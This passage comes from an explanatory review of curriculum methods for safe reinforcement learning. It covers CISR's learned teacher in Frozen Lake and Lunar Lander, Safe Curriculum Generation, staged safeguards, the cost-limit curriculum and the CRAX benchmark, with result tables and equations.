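Turchetta and colleagues started with ten random curriculum policies and trained one student under each. GP-UCB then proposed 20 more, again with one student each. They used the resulting curriculum policy to train ten new students and tested these in the original task for 10,000 steps without a teacher. They ran the whole procedure three times, with these average results:

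| Training | Success without teacher | Average return | Training failures per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 96.0% | 5.37 | 0 |
| Soft reset, one cell from a lake | 85.0% | 4.84 | 0 |
| Soft reset, two cells from a lake | 82.7% | 4.67 | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | −0.22 | 0 |
| Bandit teacher | 57.4% | 3.08 | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 4.33 | 3,076 |

The optimised curriculum starts with a soft reset and later switches to the hard reset. On the earlier path with ten risky places, an untrained student needed about 2,000 moves under hard resets. Once soft resets have raised its chance of a good move at each place to 95%, it needs only about 13 under hard resets, compared with 10.5 under soft ones, so the switch slows it only slightly.

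Students trained with soft resets alone perform decently but stop improving too early, because the penalty for mistakes is too small. Turchetta and colleagues cap the penalty for a rescue at 0.5 points in *Frozen Lake*, while a fall in the original task can lose the student the 6 points for reaching the goal. The student gets used to recovering from errors in a way that isn't possible after the teacher leaves. The later hard reset prevents such recoveries.

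The students without a teacher learned sensible policies, but slowly, and each fell into a lake about 3,076 times. They did much better than those that trained only under the hard reset, even though a fall, like a hard reset, ends all progress. The hard reset triggers one cell away from a lake, so it interrupts the student in many more places than the lakes do.

The bandit teacher in the table follows *Teacher–student curriculum learning* (2017), a general method for choosing training tasks. It picks tasks where the student is improving fastest and returns to those where performance is getting worse. It carries nothing over from earlier students, so it has to try out the interventions again within each new student's 11 stages. Fast progress under a soft reset may also not predict progress on the original task well.

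### Results in Lunar Lander

Learning is much noisier in *Lunar Lander*, so the teacher judged each curriculum policy by the average of ten students. It first tried one policy for each possible pair of interventions: the narrow funnel throughout, the wide funnel throughout, narrow then wide, and wide then narrow. GP-UCB then proposed ten more policies. The averages over three repetitions were as follows, where the episodes missing from each row ran out of time:

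| Training | Success without teacher | Crashes | Left the map | Training failures per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 89.2% | 9.5% | 0.4% | 1.7 |
| Narrow funnel | 72.7% | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.9 |
| Wide funnel | 79.2% | 18.7% | 0.4% | 3.5 |
| No teacher | 88.5% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 1,251 |

The optimised curriculum starts with the narrow funnel and then switches to the wide one. As in *Frozen Lake*, the intervention that helps a beginner comes before the one closer to the original task. Students that train only in the narrow funnel learn fast but level off early, while those that train only in the wide one learn slowly.

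The curriculum nearly eliminated failures during training, reducing them by a factor of about 700, and matched the success rate of students without a teacher. It did not make the finished students safer. In the main results, which come from one run, students taught with the curriculum failed 10.5% of landings in deployment, against 7.9% for students without a teacher. Over all three repetitions, students from the curriculum crashed more often (9.5% against 7.3%) but flew off the map less often. Counting both as failures, the totals are 9.9% with the curriculum and 9.2% without a teacher, a difference well within the variation between runs.

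### Using the curriculum on other students

A learned curriculum would be more useful if it worked for students the teacher hadn't practised on. *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2020) points out that the students in CISR differ only in how their networks are initialised. But Turchetta and colleagues tried the finished *Lunar Lander* curriculum on two other kinds of student without retraining the teacher.

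The first kind of student had noisy position sensors, with a typical error of 2.5% of the landing pad's width. The teacher still had accurate readings, as it could from laboratory-only equipment such as a motion capture system. Because the task was harder, these students trained for 20 stages instead of 15 and faced a higher maximum penalty for rescues. They succeeded in 83.4% of landings, crashed in 13.2%, and failed 2.6 times each in training. Noisy students without a teacher succeeded in 86.0% and crashed in 10.8%, but failed about 1,696 times in training.

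The second kind had a smaller network, with one hidden layer instead of two. With the curriculum, it had a 92.1% success rate and 1.9 training failures, compared with 94.5% and 1,175 without a teacher.

The curriculum, which started narrow and finished wide, beat both fixed funnels for all three kinds of student. Of the fixed funnels, the wide one was better for the original students and the noisy ones, but the narrow one was better for the students with smaller networks (81.7% against 72.2%). The best fixed funnel for one kind of student could therefore be the wrong choice for another. All the students had the same learning algorithm and the same task, so we can't tell from this result how far a curriculum can transfer.

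### What it costs to train the teacher

Training the *Frozen Lake* teacher took 30 students of 110,000 steps each, or 3.3 million steps in total. The *Lunar Lander* teacher took 14 curriculum policies with ten students each, which at 1.5 million steps per student is 210 million steps. A physical robot taking 50 steps per second would need about 49 days without a break to complete them, compared with a little over eight hours for one student.

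Students under a funnel fail between 0.9 and 3.5 times on average, so the 140 students used to train the teacher in *Lunar Lander* would have had roughly 130 to 490 training failures in total. A single student without a teacher has about 1,251. By this count, training the teacher causes fewer failures than it prevents in the first student taught afterward.

But the count excludes the tests that the teacher learns from. Turchetta and colleagues measured each student's final return in the original task, so every failure in those tests was a crash in the simulator. If each of the 140 students made 100 test landings and failed in 10% of them, this would add 1,400 crashes. On real hardware, the teacher would have to use the special safe intervention for these tests too, which would make them a less accurate measure of how well the student does alone.

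Turchetta and colleagues suggest spreading the effort of training the curriculum policy by reusing it. One could train it in simulation and apply it to physical robots, or train it on robots with one set of sensors and use it for robots with different but similarly capable sensors. The experiment with noisy sensors offers some support for the second idea, though only in simulation.

Other methods don't train a teacher in advance. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) gives this as its main difference from CISR. It adjusts the student's safety budget during training and sets the parameters by rules of thumb. *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning* also describes an option that needs less computation, in which a single learner trains once and then again under a curriculum inferred from the first attempt. That experiment concerned learning performance, not safety.

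### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper pointed out that the reported results for the optimised curriculum don't count the early students' training. The reviewer also suspected that a simple heuristic would do well with so few switches, and suggested a comparison with a teacher that switches at evenly spaced times. The reviewer thought a teacher that learns its curriculum on the same student would be a stronger test.

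Turchetta and colleagues responded with a comparison to the bandit teacher. They also pointed to the number of possible curricula and showed that their teacher's results improved from student to student. The reviewer welcomed the comparison and accepted that the teacher was learning something, but still wanted to know whether a large share of the possible curricula would perform well anyway.

This objection is hard to dismiss, especially for *Lunar Lander*. The first four policies the teacher tried already covered every possible order, and a designer who guessed "narrow first" would only have to choose among 14 switching times. The experiments provide good evidence that two interventions in the right order beat either one alone, but much weaker evidence that a learned switching rule beats a switch halfway through training.

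Another reviewer questioned the claim that the teacher doesn't need the student's reward function. In principle the teacher can judge progress by its own measure, but in the experiments it used the student's return. For the robot by the stairwell, somebody would have to give the teacher a score for crossing the room as well as the location of the stairs.

A third reviewer asked why the teacher doesn't use features of the environment, which might help it learn which states are unsafe. Turchetta and colleagues mention that a teacher could record where the student needs rescuing. Their implementation records only the return and the number of rescues, so it can't distinguish a robot that struggles beside the stairwell from one that struggles at the door. The same reviewer criticised the lack of real-world tests and noted that the first few students have a worse experience than later ones, which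 could matter ethically in real life. Turchetta and colleagues had mentioned tutoring systems for people as a possible application.

Turchetta and colleagues call their class of curriculum policies "quite simplistic" in their conclusion. They expect a richer class to need a way for the teacher to learn from fewer students and a measure of how similar two interventions are, so that the teacher could apply its experience with one to the other.

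### Later teachers

Several later methods also change the safeguards during training, but a person designs the sequence or rule they follow. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) trains a student under a series of increasingly detailed safety rules. Each safeguard is a finite-state machine, a simple program that tracks events such as whether the student has picked up a tool. If the student breaks the current rule, the machine enters a state it can't leave, and the student receives a penalty instead of its normal reward.

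One of their tests is a grid world based on the video game *Minecraft*. The first safeguards forbid any contact with lava or a monster called a creeper. A later one lets the student cross lava once it has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. The last also lets it deal with the creeper once it has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table, where it could make a sword. When the student reaches a new stage of a safeguard, it starts from the values it learned at earlier stages, so its caution carries over.

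Over ten runs, students trained with the full sequence had fewer violations and a higher return than students trained only with the final safeguard. Students with only the final safeguard did not explore the most rewarding parts of the map. The full sequence also matched the return of ordinary reinforcement learning, with orders of magnitude fewer violations. Results were similar in a game based on *Doom*, where the student learns from images. Omi and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to find security flaws in code. The model learned when the instructions used to score its answers became more demanding in steps, but not when training began with the most complicated instructions.

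These results, from more varied tasks than CISR's, support the idea that a sequence of safeguards can work better than the final one alone. But these safeguards penalise violations rather than prevent them, so the student still has to make some mistakes to learn the rules. Designers also chose the order by hand, and the experiments compared the sequence with the final safeguard alone, not with other orders.

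A teacher can also adapt to the student through a fixed feedback rule. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, train a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. The teacher is a driving policy that has already trained in a simpler environment. It takes over for the rest of the episode when the student's cost exceeds a threshold $h$, where the cost measures how far the gap to another vehicle falls short of 1.2 seconds of travel. After every 4,000 steps, the threshold changes according to

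$$h_{e+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(h_e + \eta\,(f^* - \hat f_e),\; 0,\; h_{\max}\big).$$

Here $\hat f_e$ is the share of recent steps on which the teacher was in control, $f^*$ is a reference share, and "clip" keeps the threshold between 0 and its maximum. Huang and colleagues set the step size $\eta$ to 0.5, and of the four reference shares they tried, 5% gave the highest reward. With these values, the teacher withdraws slowly when the student is safe and returns quickly when it gets into trouble. If the teacher has been in control 25% of the time, the threshold falls by 0.1 and the teacher steps in sooner. If it has been in control only 1% of the time, the threshold rises by 0.02.

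In tests after training, in medium traffic, the car crashed in 1% of episodes. When Huang and colleagues replaced the adaptive rule with a fixed one, it crashed in 6%, about the same as a car trained with a Lagrangian method and no teacher (5%). The student also learned to drive better than its teacher, with an average reward of 47 against 30. When the researchers replayed recorded traffic from an American motorway around the simulated car, the crash rate rose to 9%. The adaptive rule needs no earlier students, and the comparison with a fixed rule isolates the benefit of adapting the safeguard more directly than CISR's experiments do. However, the results come from simulation, and the rule requires a policy that can already drive.

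*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of safeguard, a shield that lists the permitted actions for each state, and revises it as the student gathers data. Some of these data have to come from actions that the shield doesn't currently permit, so improving the shield means giving up some safety.

The closest test on hardware is *Robot Trains Robot*, which compares gradually lowering the humanoid with a robot arm to keeping the arm's support constant at a high or low level. With high support throughout, the humanoid's reward rose quickly in training, then collapsed when the arm was lower in the test. With low support throughout, it fell often early in training, which gave it poor data to learn from, and it improved more slowly. In a walking test at 0.15 metres per second, the 3.4-kilogram humanoid pulled on the arm with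 a vertical force of about 1 newton, or about 3% of its weight, after training with gradually decreasing support, compared with 2.4 newtons after constant high support and 3.2 after constant low support.

This is the same pattern as in *Frozen Lake* and *Lunar Lander*, but on a real robot and after only about 20 minutes of training. However, the humanoid had already learned to walk in simulation, and it remained attached to the arm during the test. People designed and tuned the schedule for this task, which *Robot Trains Robot* lists as a limitation. A teacher like CISR's, which learns its schedule from earlier students, would first have to train many students, either in simulation or on real humanoids, which would wear out many robots.

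## Choosing safer training tasks first

Pulling a robot back from a stairwell requires a second controller, a robot arm or an alert person. A teacher without any of these can still choose the robot's task before each episode, for instance by moving the charging point gradually closer to the stairs. Nobody intervenes once an episode starts, so the robot can still fall.

### Contexts and target tasks

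A context is the set of numbers that specifies one training task, such as the coordinates of the charging point. Koprulu and colleagues call the resulting family of problems a contextual CMDP. Each context $x$ gives an ordinary CMDP,

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \langle S, A, p_x, r_x, c_x, p_{0,x}, \gamma \rangle.$$

The states $S$, actions $A$ and discount factor $\gamma$ are the same in every context, but the transition probabilities $p_x$, rewards $r_x$, costs $c_x$ and starting positions $p_{0,x}$ may differ. The student learns a single policy for all contexts. It observes the context, so the robot knows where the charging point is.

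The target distribution $\varphi$ describes which tasks the student will face after training and how often. The student has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varphi}\big[V_r^\pi(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varphi}\big[V_c^\pi(x)\big] \le \kappa,$$

where $V_r^\pi(x)$ and $V_c^\pi(x)$ are the expected return and expected cost of policy $\pi$ in context $x$. The limit now applies to an average over tasks as well as over episodes. Suppose there are ten equally likely charging points and the limit is one fall in a hundred episodes. A policy that falls in 10% of episodes at one charging point and never at the other nine still meets it.

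Without a curriculum, the student trains on tasks drawn from $\varphi$ from the first episode. A curriculum replaces $\varphi$ with a sequence of distributions that gradually approaches it. Constraint violation regret counts excess cost only in the tasks the student trains on, so a teacher can reduce it by setting tasks in which the current policy has a low cost. But a teacher could also reduce it by never setting a hard task, so regret is hard to interpret unless the student is also tested on the target tasks.

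### How an ordinary curriculum leads across the hazards

Most methods that choose tasks automatically consider only reward or learning progress. Koprulu and colleagues show the consequences in the safety-maze, a small simulated world. The student starts in the bottom left corner of a square map and must reach a goal. A safe route runs along the bottom, up the right-hand side and back along the top, and hazards and walls fill much of the space between. The student loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, and incurs a cost of 0.25 when it enters the hazards.

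The context consists of the goal's position and its tolerance, which is how close the student must get to the goal. Tolerances range from 0.25 to 5 on a map 18 units wide. The target goals lie along the top row. The cost limit is zero, so the student has to take the long way round.

CURROT, a method that Klink and colleagues published in 2022, treats the choice of tasks as a transport problem. It measures how far the current distribution of tasks $\varrho$ is from the target distribution by the Wasserstein distance,

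$$W_2(\varrho,\varphi) = \Big(\min_{\Gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\Gamma}\,\|x-y\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is a way of pairing current tasks $x$ with target tasks $y$. If the distributions were two heaps of sand, this would measure how far one has to carry the sand to turn the first heap into the second, using the most economical plan. After each round of training, CURROT chooses the next distribution by solving

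$$\min_{\varrho}\; W_2(\varrho,\varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_r^{\pi}(x)\ge\zeta \;\text{ wherever } \varrho(x)>0, \qquad W_2(\varrho,\varrho_+)\le\epsilon.$$

The first condition allows only tasks in which the student's expected return is at least $\zeta$. In the second, $\varrho_+$ is the distribution of tasks the student has recently done well in, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the new tasks may differ from those.

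Neither condition includes cost, and the distance is measured in a straight line. Suppose the robot's first charging point is 6 metres south of the final one, with the stairwell between them, and the only safe way round is a corridor 8 metres to the east. A goal in the middle of the stairwell is 3 metres from the final one. A goal halfway up the corridor is 8.5 metres from it, further than the first charging point. A teacher that minimises this distance will therefore choose the stairwell goal over the corridor goal.

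In the safety-maze, CURROT placed most of its early goals inside the hazards. A student with such a goal can either enter the hazards and incur the cost or stay out and fail the task. CURROT's students eventually learned the safe route, and their final policies reached all the target goals at zero cost, but they had accumulated high regret by then.

### Safe Curriculum Generation

The remedy that Koprulu and colleagues propose is called Safe Curriculum Generation, or SCG. It keeps CURROT's optimisation problem and adds a condition on cost:

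$$V_c^{\pi}(x)\le\tilde\kappa \quad \text{wherever } \varrho(x)>0.$$

This condition's limit $\tilde\kappa$ applies to each task separately, while the student's limit $\kappa$ applies to the average. In the experiments, $\kappa$ was zero in every domain, but $\tilde\kappa$ was 0.25 in the safety-maze and 1 in the other domains, so the teacher could set tasks in which the student still incurred some cost.

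In each round, the teacher draws 20 or 40 tasks from the current distribution. The student attempts them, and a constrained learning algorithm updates its policy. The teacher then sorts the tasks into successes and failures, uses the results to estimate $V_r$ and $V_c$ for tasks the student hasn't tried, and solves for the next distribution. The definition of a success changes during training.

At first only safety counts. A task is a success if its cost was no higher than the median cost of the successes already stored. Since new successes replace old ones, the median tends to fall, and the standard becomes stricter. The teacher builds $\varrho_+$ by placing a bell-shaped distribution around each stored task, with the most weight on the cheapest ones. The width of each bell is

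$$\sigma_i = \max\Big(\sigma_{\min},\; 2\,\frac{G_c(x_i)-\tilde\kappa}{C_{\max}-\tilde\kappa}\Big),$$

where $G_c(x_i)$ is the cost the student incurred in task $x_i$ and $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost so far. With $\tilde\kappa = 1$ and a highest cost of 9, a task that cost 5 gets a width of 1, so the teacher searches widely around it for something safer. A task that cost 1 gets the minimum width of 0.001. This search lets the teacher find safe tasks that don't lie on the straight line to the target.

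When the median cost drops to $\tilde\kappa$, the teacher switches to storing tasks whose return is at least the median return, until that median reaches $\zeta$. From then on, a task must meet both thresholds to count as a success, and the teacher moves the distribution towards the target as CURROT does.

In the safety-maze, this procedure places goals along the bottom row first and then in the right-hand column, and gradually reduces their tolerance. It also places some goals on hazards and walls, but with a tolerance large enough that the student can reach them from safe ground.

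### Results in three domains

Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG in the safety-maze and in two tasks with simulated distance sensors. In safety-goal, the student drives a car to a goal past a group of hazards. In safety-push, the student pushes a box to the goal, with hazards in the middle, a safe corridor on either side and a dead end that can trap it. They trained ten students per method in the maze and five per method in each of the other two tasks.

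They compared SCG with CURROT, four other published curriculum methods, and training directly on the target tasks. They also built two simple safe versions of CURROT. One replaces the reward condition with a cost condition, and the other subtracts the cost from the reward. Every student used PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the widely used reinforcement learning algorithm PPO with the Lagrangian method.

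SCG's final policies had zero cost and the highest success rate in all three domains. CURROT's also had zero cost, but their success rate was lower than SCG's in the two domains other than the maze. The other four published methods did worse. Koprulu and colleagues also tested the median performance of SCG's policies at individual goals, with the smallest tolerance. The policies succeeded without cost at every goal except some just above the hazards in safety-goal, so the good averages did not hide unsafe behavior at the other goals.

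Koprulu and colleagues report that SCG had the lowest regret among methods that reached both zero cost and the highest success rate. In safety-push, it had the lowest regret of any method. In safety-goal, the two safe versions of CURROT ended with regret as low as SCG's, but their students learned the task less reliably. In the maze, direct training had the lowest regret, but its students often failed to learn the task. They may have been too cautious to go near the hazards. A student that gives up can be safer, so SCG's advantage is that its students stay fairly safe while learning to reach the goal.

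The curriculum also doesn't make the student safe on the target tasks any sooner. Koprulu and colleagues calculated what the regret in the maze would have been if they had measured each intermediate policy on the target tasks. By this measure, SCG's regret was the last to level off. Its students remained unsafe on the target tasks for longer, but the teacher did not set them those tasks until later.

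### Leaving out the safety phase

Koprulu and colleagues removed parts of SCG one at a time in safety-push to find out which ones matter. Without the first two phases, the teacher looked for tasks that met both thresholds from the start. This version had the highest regret and was the only one that fell short of the best median success rate. Skipping only the reward phase barely affected regret but slowed learning slightly.

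Skipping only the safety phase raised regret a little. The median student still finished with zero cost, but several of the five finished with unsafe policies, though their costs were small. All versions ended with the same target tasks and cost limit, so the difference in final safety seems to come from what the students practised at the beginning. Five students are too few to estimate how often skipping the safety phase leads to an unsafe policy.

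Making the curriculum stricter did not make the final policies safer. With $\tilde\kappa$ at 0.5 instead of 1, some students had lower regret, but results varied much more and several students had a non-zero cost on the target tasks. The balance between safety and reward in the early phases also affected regret. In the reported version, reward gradually gains a quarter of the weight during the safety phase. When it gained half, regret was the highest of the four settings tested.

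Koprulu and colleagues acknowledge that SCG gives no guarantee on total safety violations, though they suggest combining it with a learning algorithm that guarantees safety. They also note that it depends on the task distribution it starts from. If the first tasks are unsafe, the teacher may need several rounds to find safer ones. The teacher estimates how unsafe a task is from the student's attempts, so it learns that a charging point is too close to the stairs only after the robot falls. The designer of the stairwell robot therefore needs to know some safe tasks before training starts.

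### Small steps in a fixed order

A person can also design the whole sequence by hand. Toonen and Simão did this in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* for a simulated robot that must reach a goal among hazards. They set a cost limit because small costs may be tolerable, for example when rough ground uses extra energy. The limit was 5 per episode, enough to cross the edge of a hazard but not its centre.

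Their sequence has seven tasks, and the last is the target. Each adds one difficulty to the previous one, such as a hazard on the straight line to the goal. The changes are small, so most of what the student has learned remains useful. In the static version, the student changes tasks after 10, 20, 40, 100, 300 and 700 epochs of 1,000 steps each. Toonen and Simão give the later tasks more time because they are harder. They also move the student on before it fully masters a task, partly to save time and partly because habits too closely suited to an easy task might be unsafe in the next one.

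They first took the fifth task as the target and trained students using six constrained learning algorithms, with and without the curriculum. Most had lower regret with the curriculum and about the same return. Without the curriculum, only two of the six had lower regret than ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, whereas most did with the curriculum.

In the adaptive version, each student moves on once it has completed an episode with an expected cost of at most $\beta$ times the limit, and has done so in a set number of epochs. Setting $\beta$ above 1 lets students advance sooner, while a value below 1 requires them to be safer than the limit requires. Unlike CISR, the method doesn't need earlier students.

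With PPO-Lagrangian, the adaptive curriculum had the lowest regret on each of the three hardest targets, followed by the static one. Students that train directly on a hard task incur very high costs at first, before they know how to steer towards a goal. The easier tasks teach them to steer where there is less to hit. Return was slightly lower with either curriculum, but the share of test episodes that reached the goal within the cost limit differed less between versions. On the final task, this share stayed low for every version.

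Unlike the static rule, the adaptive rule does not guarantee that a student reaches the target task. Most students trained with PPO-Lagrangian eventually reached it, but many trained with two other algorithms, CUP and FOCOPS, never did. A student that never reaches the target can have an excellent safety record in training because it has never attempted the task it was meant to learn. Toonen and Simão suggest recording when successful students advance and using those times to build a better fixed schedule, since a fixed schedule always ends at the target.

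### When a curriculum helps and when it doesn't

The evidence so far comes from tasks that the researchers designed to study curricula. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more general benchmark of simulated robot tasks, each with three difficulty levels. It runs on graphics processors, at up to about 100 times the speed of earlier safety benchmarks. All tasks have a cost limit of 25 per episode.

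Tomilin and colleagues compared direct training on Level 3 with a curriculum that divides the same number of steps equally between the three levels. At the benchmark's usual 500 million steps, a student with the curriculum would get only 167 million on Level 3. Even so, the curriculum gave better results in three of the four tasks they discuss. The figures below are for PPO-Lagrangian with direct training, and show how much room for improvement there was:

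| Task | From Level 1 to Level 3 | Reward, Level 1 | Reward, Level 3 | Cost, Level 3 | Effect of curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Reach | 4 to 10 hazards around a robot arm | 100.2 | 18.5 | 23.1 | Better for most algorithms |
| Walker Pathway | Largest gap between hazards from 6 m to 2 m | 8,974 | 2,076 | 14.8 | Better |
| Humanoid Height | Height limit from 1.30 m to 1.00 m | 2,793 | 1,984 | 6.2 | Better |
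| Point Goal | 12 to 20 hazards, with smaller goals | 34.3 | 7.0 | 18.8 | No improvement |

In all four tasks, direct training on Level 3 already kept the cost below 25, but the rewards were low. In Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot must avoid stepping on hazards, the students were so cautious that they used little more than half the permitted cost. There, the curriculum taught them to walk well while staying within the limit. Tomilin and colleagues measure violations during training only for direct training on Level 1, so their experiment cannot show whether the curriculum also makes training safer.

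Point Goal may have shown no gain because its levels don't form a simple progression. With direct training, two other algorithms, P3O and FOCOPS, got higher rewards on Level 3 than on Level 1 (56.0 against 33.6, and 63.6 against 37.2). The choice of algorithm made a large difference. On Level 3, P3O's reward was eight times that of PPO-Lagrangian, and its cost of 23.5 was within the limit.

Tomilin and colleagues also tried the opposite order, in which the student learns the task first and safety second. The student trained on Level 3 without a constraint for half the steps and with a constrained algorithm for the rest. In Reacher Reach, all the algorithms except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit at the end. This order helped only in Walker Pathway, perhaps because the student had less to unlearn. An unconstrained student had a cost of 37 there, compared with 106 in Reacher Reach and 193 in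 Point Goal.

The benchmark also gives an idea of how far to trust experiments with few students. On Level 1, the 95% confidence interval extended on average 22% to either side of the mean score with five students per method, and 40% with three. Koprulu and colleagues trained five students per method in two of their three domains, so small differences between methods in those domains could easily be due to chance.

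### Practising where safety is uncertain

A curriculum can also search for tasks the student might fail, so that the student practises them before deployment. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses this approach to obtain a statistical guarantee on the finished policy.

The simplest guarantee of this kind comes from counting. Suppose the robot completes 1,000 test episodes without a fall. If its true probability of falling were $\varepsilon$, the chance of such a clean record would be

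$$(1-\varepsilon)^{1000}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.007$, this is less than one in a thousand, so the tester can state with 99.9% confidence that the robot falls in fewer than 0.7% of episodes. "Approximately safe" refers to the 0.7%, because the guarantee allows some falls. "Probably" refers to the 99.9%, because the robot may have passed the test by luck. Showing with the same confidence that the robot falls in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes would require about 69,000 episodes without a fall.

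Prashant and Easwaran extend this to policies that sometimes fail, and they calculate both lower and upper bounds on the failure probability. To find where the failures come from, they use 1,000 sampled episodes to construct two barrier certificates, which are functions that mark the states from which the policy tends to stay safe. The stricter certificate marks a smaller region than the other. States in the larger region but not the smaller are "tentatively unsafe".

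A second round of training focuses on these states. A neural network that has learned to compress and reconstruct the student's observations generates new states like these. In one version of the method, an expert places the student directly in such states, which requires a highly configurable simulator. In the other, the teacher searches past episodes for starting positions that led to such states and trains the student from those positions.

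The tests used a simulated four-legged robot and a pole-balancing task. Students trained for 100,000 episodes with PPO and then for another 100,000 with one of several methods. These are the bounds on the probability of a violation, at a 99.9% confidence level:

| Training | Four-legged robot | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Second round with ordinary PPO | 20–45% | 21–43% |
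| Second round with curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Second round on tentatively unsafe states | 9–18% | 10–15% |

The targeted practice narrowed the bounds the most and also raised the average reward, from 0.62 to 0.94 of the maximum for the four-legged robot. But the result is still far from what most people would call safe, since a robot that goes down the stairs in 10% to 15% of its episodes would soon break. If the true rate is in that range, the 1,000 episodes used for the estimate include roughly 100 to 150 violations, so this kind of test should be run in a simulator.

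The guarantee also depends on Prashant and Easwaran's assumptions that every starting state is safe and that the sampled episodes are representative of deployment. If somebody moves the charging point or polishes the floor after the test, the bounds no longer apply. They hold for one fixed policy, so the tester has to recalculate them if the student keeps learning.

### When a designer can choose the tasks

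All these methods require someone to be able to change the task. In a simulator, this takes a line of code. On a real site, moving walls, obstacles or a stairwell is harder than changing the goal, which may be just a pair of coordinates. The robot can practise driving to a spot on the floor as easily as to a charging point.

The number of changes matters too. With Koprulu and colleagues' settings, SCG sets 20,000 tasks in the safety-maze, 12,000 in safety-push and 3,000 in safety-goal, too many to set up if each one meant rearranging a room. Toonen and Simão's static sequence needs only six changes, which a person could make by hand, for instance by adding barriers or soft obstacles to a test area.

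The task also needs a safer version. A wheeled robot can practise far from the stairs because the danger is in one place. A walking robot can fall over anywhere, so moving its goal protects it very little, and the designer would have to make some other part of the task easier.

Even then, a beginner whose goal is on the near side of the room may wander off in the wrong direction, and SCG does not intervene when the student breaks the limit. If easier tasks reduce the chance of a fall from 20% to 1% per episode, a student that trains for 1,000 episodes will still fall ten times on average, so a robot training beside an open stairwell still needs a mechanism that can stop it at the edge.

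## Changing the safety limit during training

A teacher that cannot stop the robot or rearrange the room can still change the cost limit. Under the Lagrangian method, the penalty for a fall rises only while the expected cost exceeds the limit, so a robot with a limit of 0.2 can fall in a fifth of its episodes without the penalty increasing.

A teacher can start with a looser limit than the final one and tighten it, so that the student learns first to reach the goal and then to do so safely. The student will probably exceed the final limit during training, so this order suits simulators and other settings where violations do little harm. The teacher can also start with a stricter limit and relax it. This leaves the least room for error early in training, when the student's policy is least reliable, but the student may explore too little to find the goal.

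### Limits that are too tight or too loose

A strict limit can prevent a student from learning the task. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), existing methods that must reach zero cost either keep violating the constraint or perform the task very poorly. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a multiple of the final limit and reduces it in equal steps, for two reasons. Early in training, the student's estimates of future cost are inaccurate, so a strict limit may penalise safe actions. The student may also settle in a safe region before it has explored enough to learn the task.

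However, a student with low returns isn't always standing still. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same limit of 20 to six simulated robot tasks, and returns in two of them, Push and Button, fell to almost nothing. Students trained with PPO-Lagrangian still had costs of 19.8 and 18.5 in these two tasks, close to the limit.

Limits that are too loose can lead to many more crashes. In one simulated train task in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), students with a safety budget of 0.1 crashed 124 times on average during training, compared with 0.3 times for a budget of 0.001. The larger budget raised the final return only from 9.4 to 10.2, and some students trained with it also crashed in tests.

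### The cost-limit curriculum

*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) studies tasks in which the final limit applies only after training. Its example is a rescue worker who can survive for three minutes in icy water but practises in warmer water, where 15 minutes is safe. Its method, the Cost-Limit Curriculum (CLiC), tightens the cost limit as training goes on, and works with any learning algorithm that accepts such a limit.

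The simplest version follows a fixed schedule. If $p$ is the fraction of training completed, the limit is

$$\kappa(p) = \kappa_{\text{final}} + w(p)\,(\kappa_{\text{start}} - \kappa_{\text{final}}),$$

where the weight $w(p)$ falls from 1 to 0 in one of three ways:

$$w_{\text{linear}} = 1-p, \qquad w_{\text{cosine}} = \cos\frac{\pi p}{2}, \qquad w_{\text{exponential}} = \frac{e^{-p}-e^{-1}}{1-e^{-1}}.$$

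When the limit goes from 25 to 5, the linear schedule reaches 15 halfway through training. The cosine schedule is at 19.1 because it tightens slowly at first, and the exponential schedule is at 12.6.

Shperberg and colleagues show what these schedules can and cannot do in RiverGrid, a small grid world with a river. The student must reach a goal, and the cost is the number of steps it spends on river tiles. They tried two algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO keeps each change to the policy small and chooses a new policy whose estimated cost is within the limit.

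In one map, the student must cross at least five river tiles and the limit is five, so only a student that goes straight across can reach the goal within the limit. Both kinds of student ended up staying at their starting position when trained at this limit from the start, but both found the crossing with any of the three schedules. A looser limit lets a beginner wander in the river long enough to discover the goal on the other side.

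In another map, the final limit is one river tile, and there is a dry route around the water. Both kinds of student found the dry route when trained at the final limit from the start, but with all three schedules they ended with a policy that broke that limit. This is likely because they learned to cross the river while a looser limit allowed it, and small changes to that policy didn't lead to the dry route.

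### A teacher that waits for the student

A fixed schedule tightens the limit whether or not the student has learned anything. Shperberg and colleagues therefore designed a dynamic teacher, which works as follows:

1. It compares the student's average return and cost over the latest window of episodes with those over the window before. If both have changed by at most 10%, it treats the student's policy as settled.
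2. If the policy has settled within the current limit, the teacher tightens the limit.
3. If the policy has settled above the current limit, the teacher adds random noise to the student's actions, to help it find something else.

With $\bar C$ as the student's average cost in the latest window and $n$ as the number of episodes left, the new limit is

$$\kappa_{\text{new}} = \max\Big(\kappa_{\text{final}},\; \bar C - \frac{\bar C-\kappa_{\text{final}}}{n}\Big).$$

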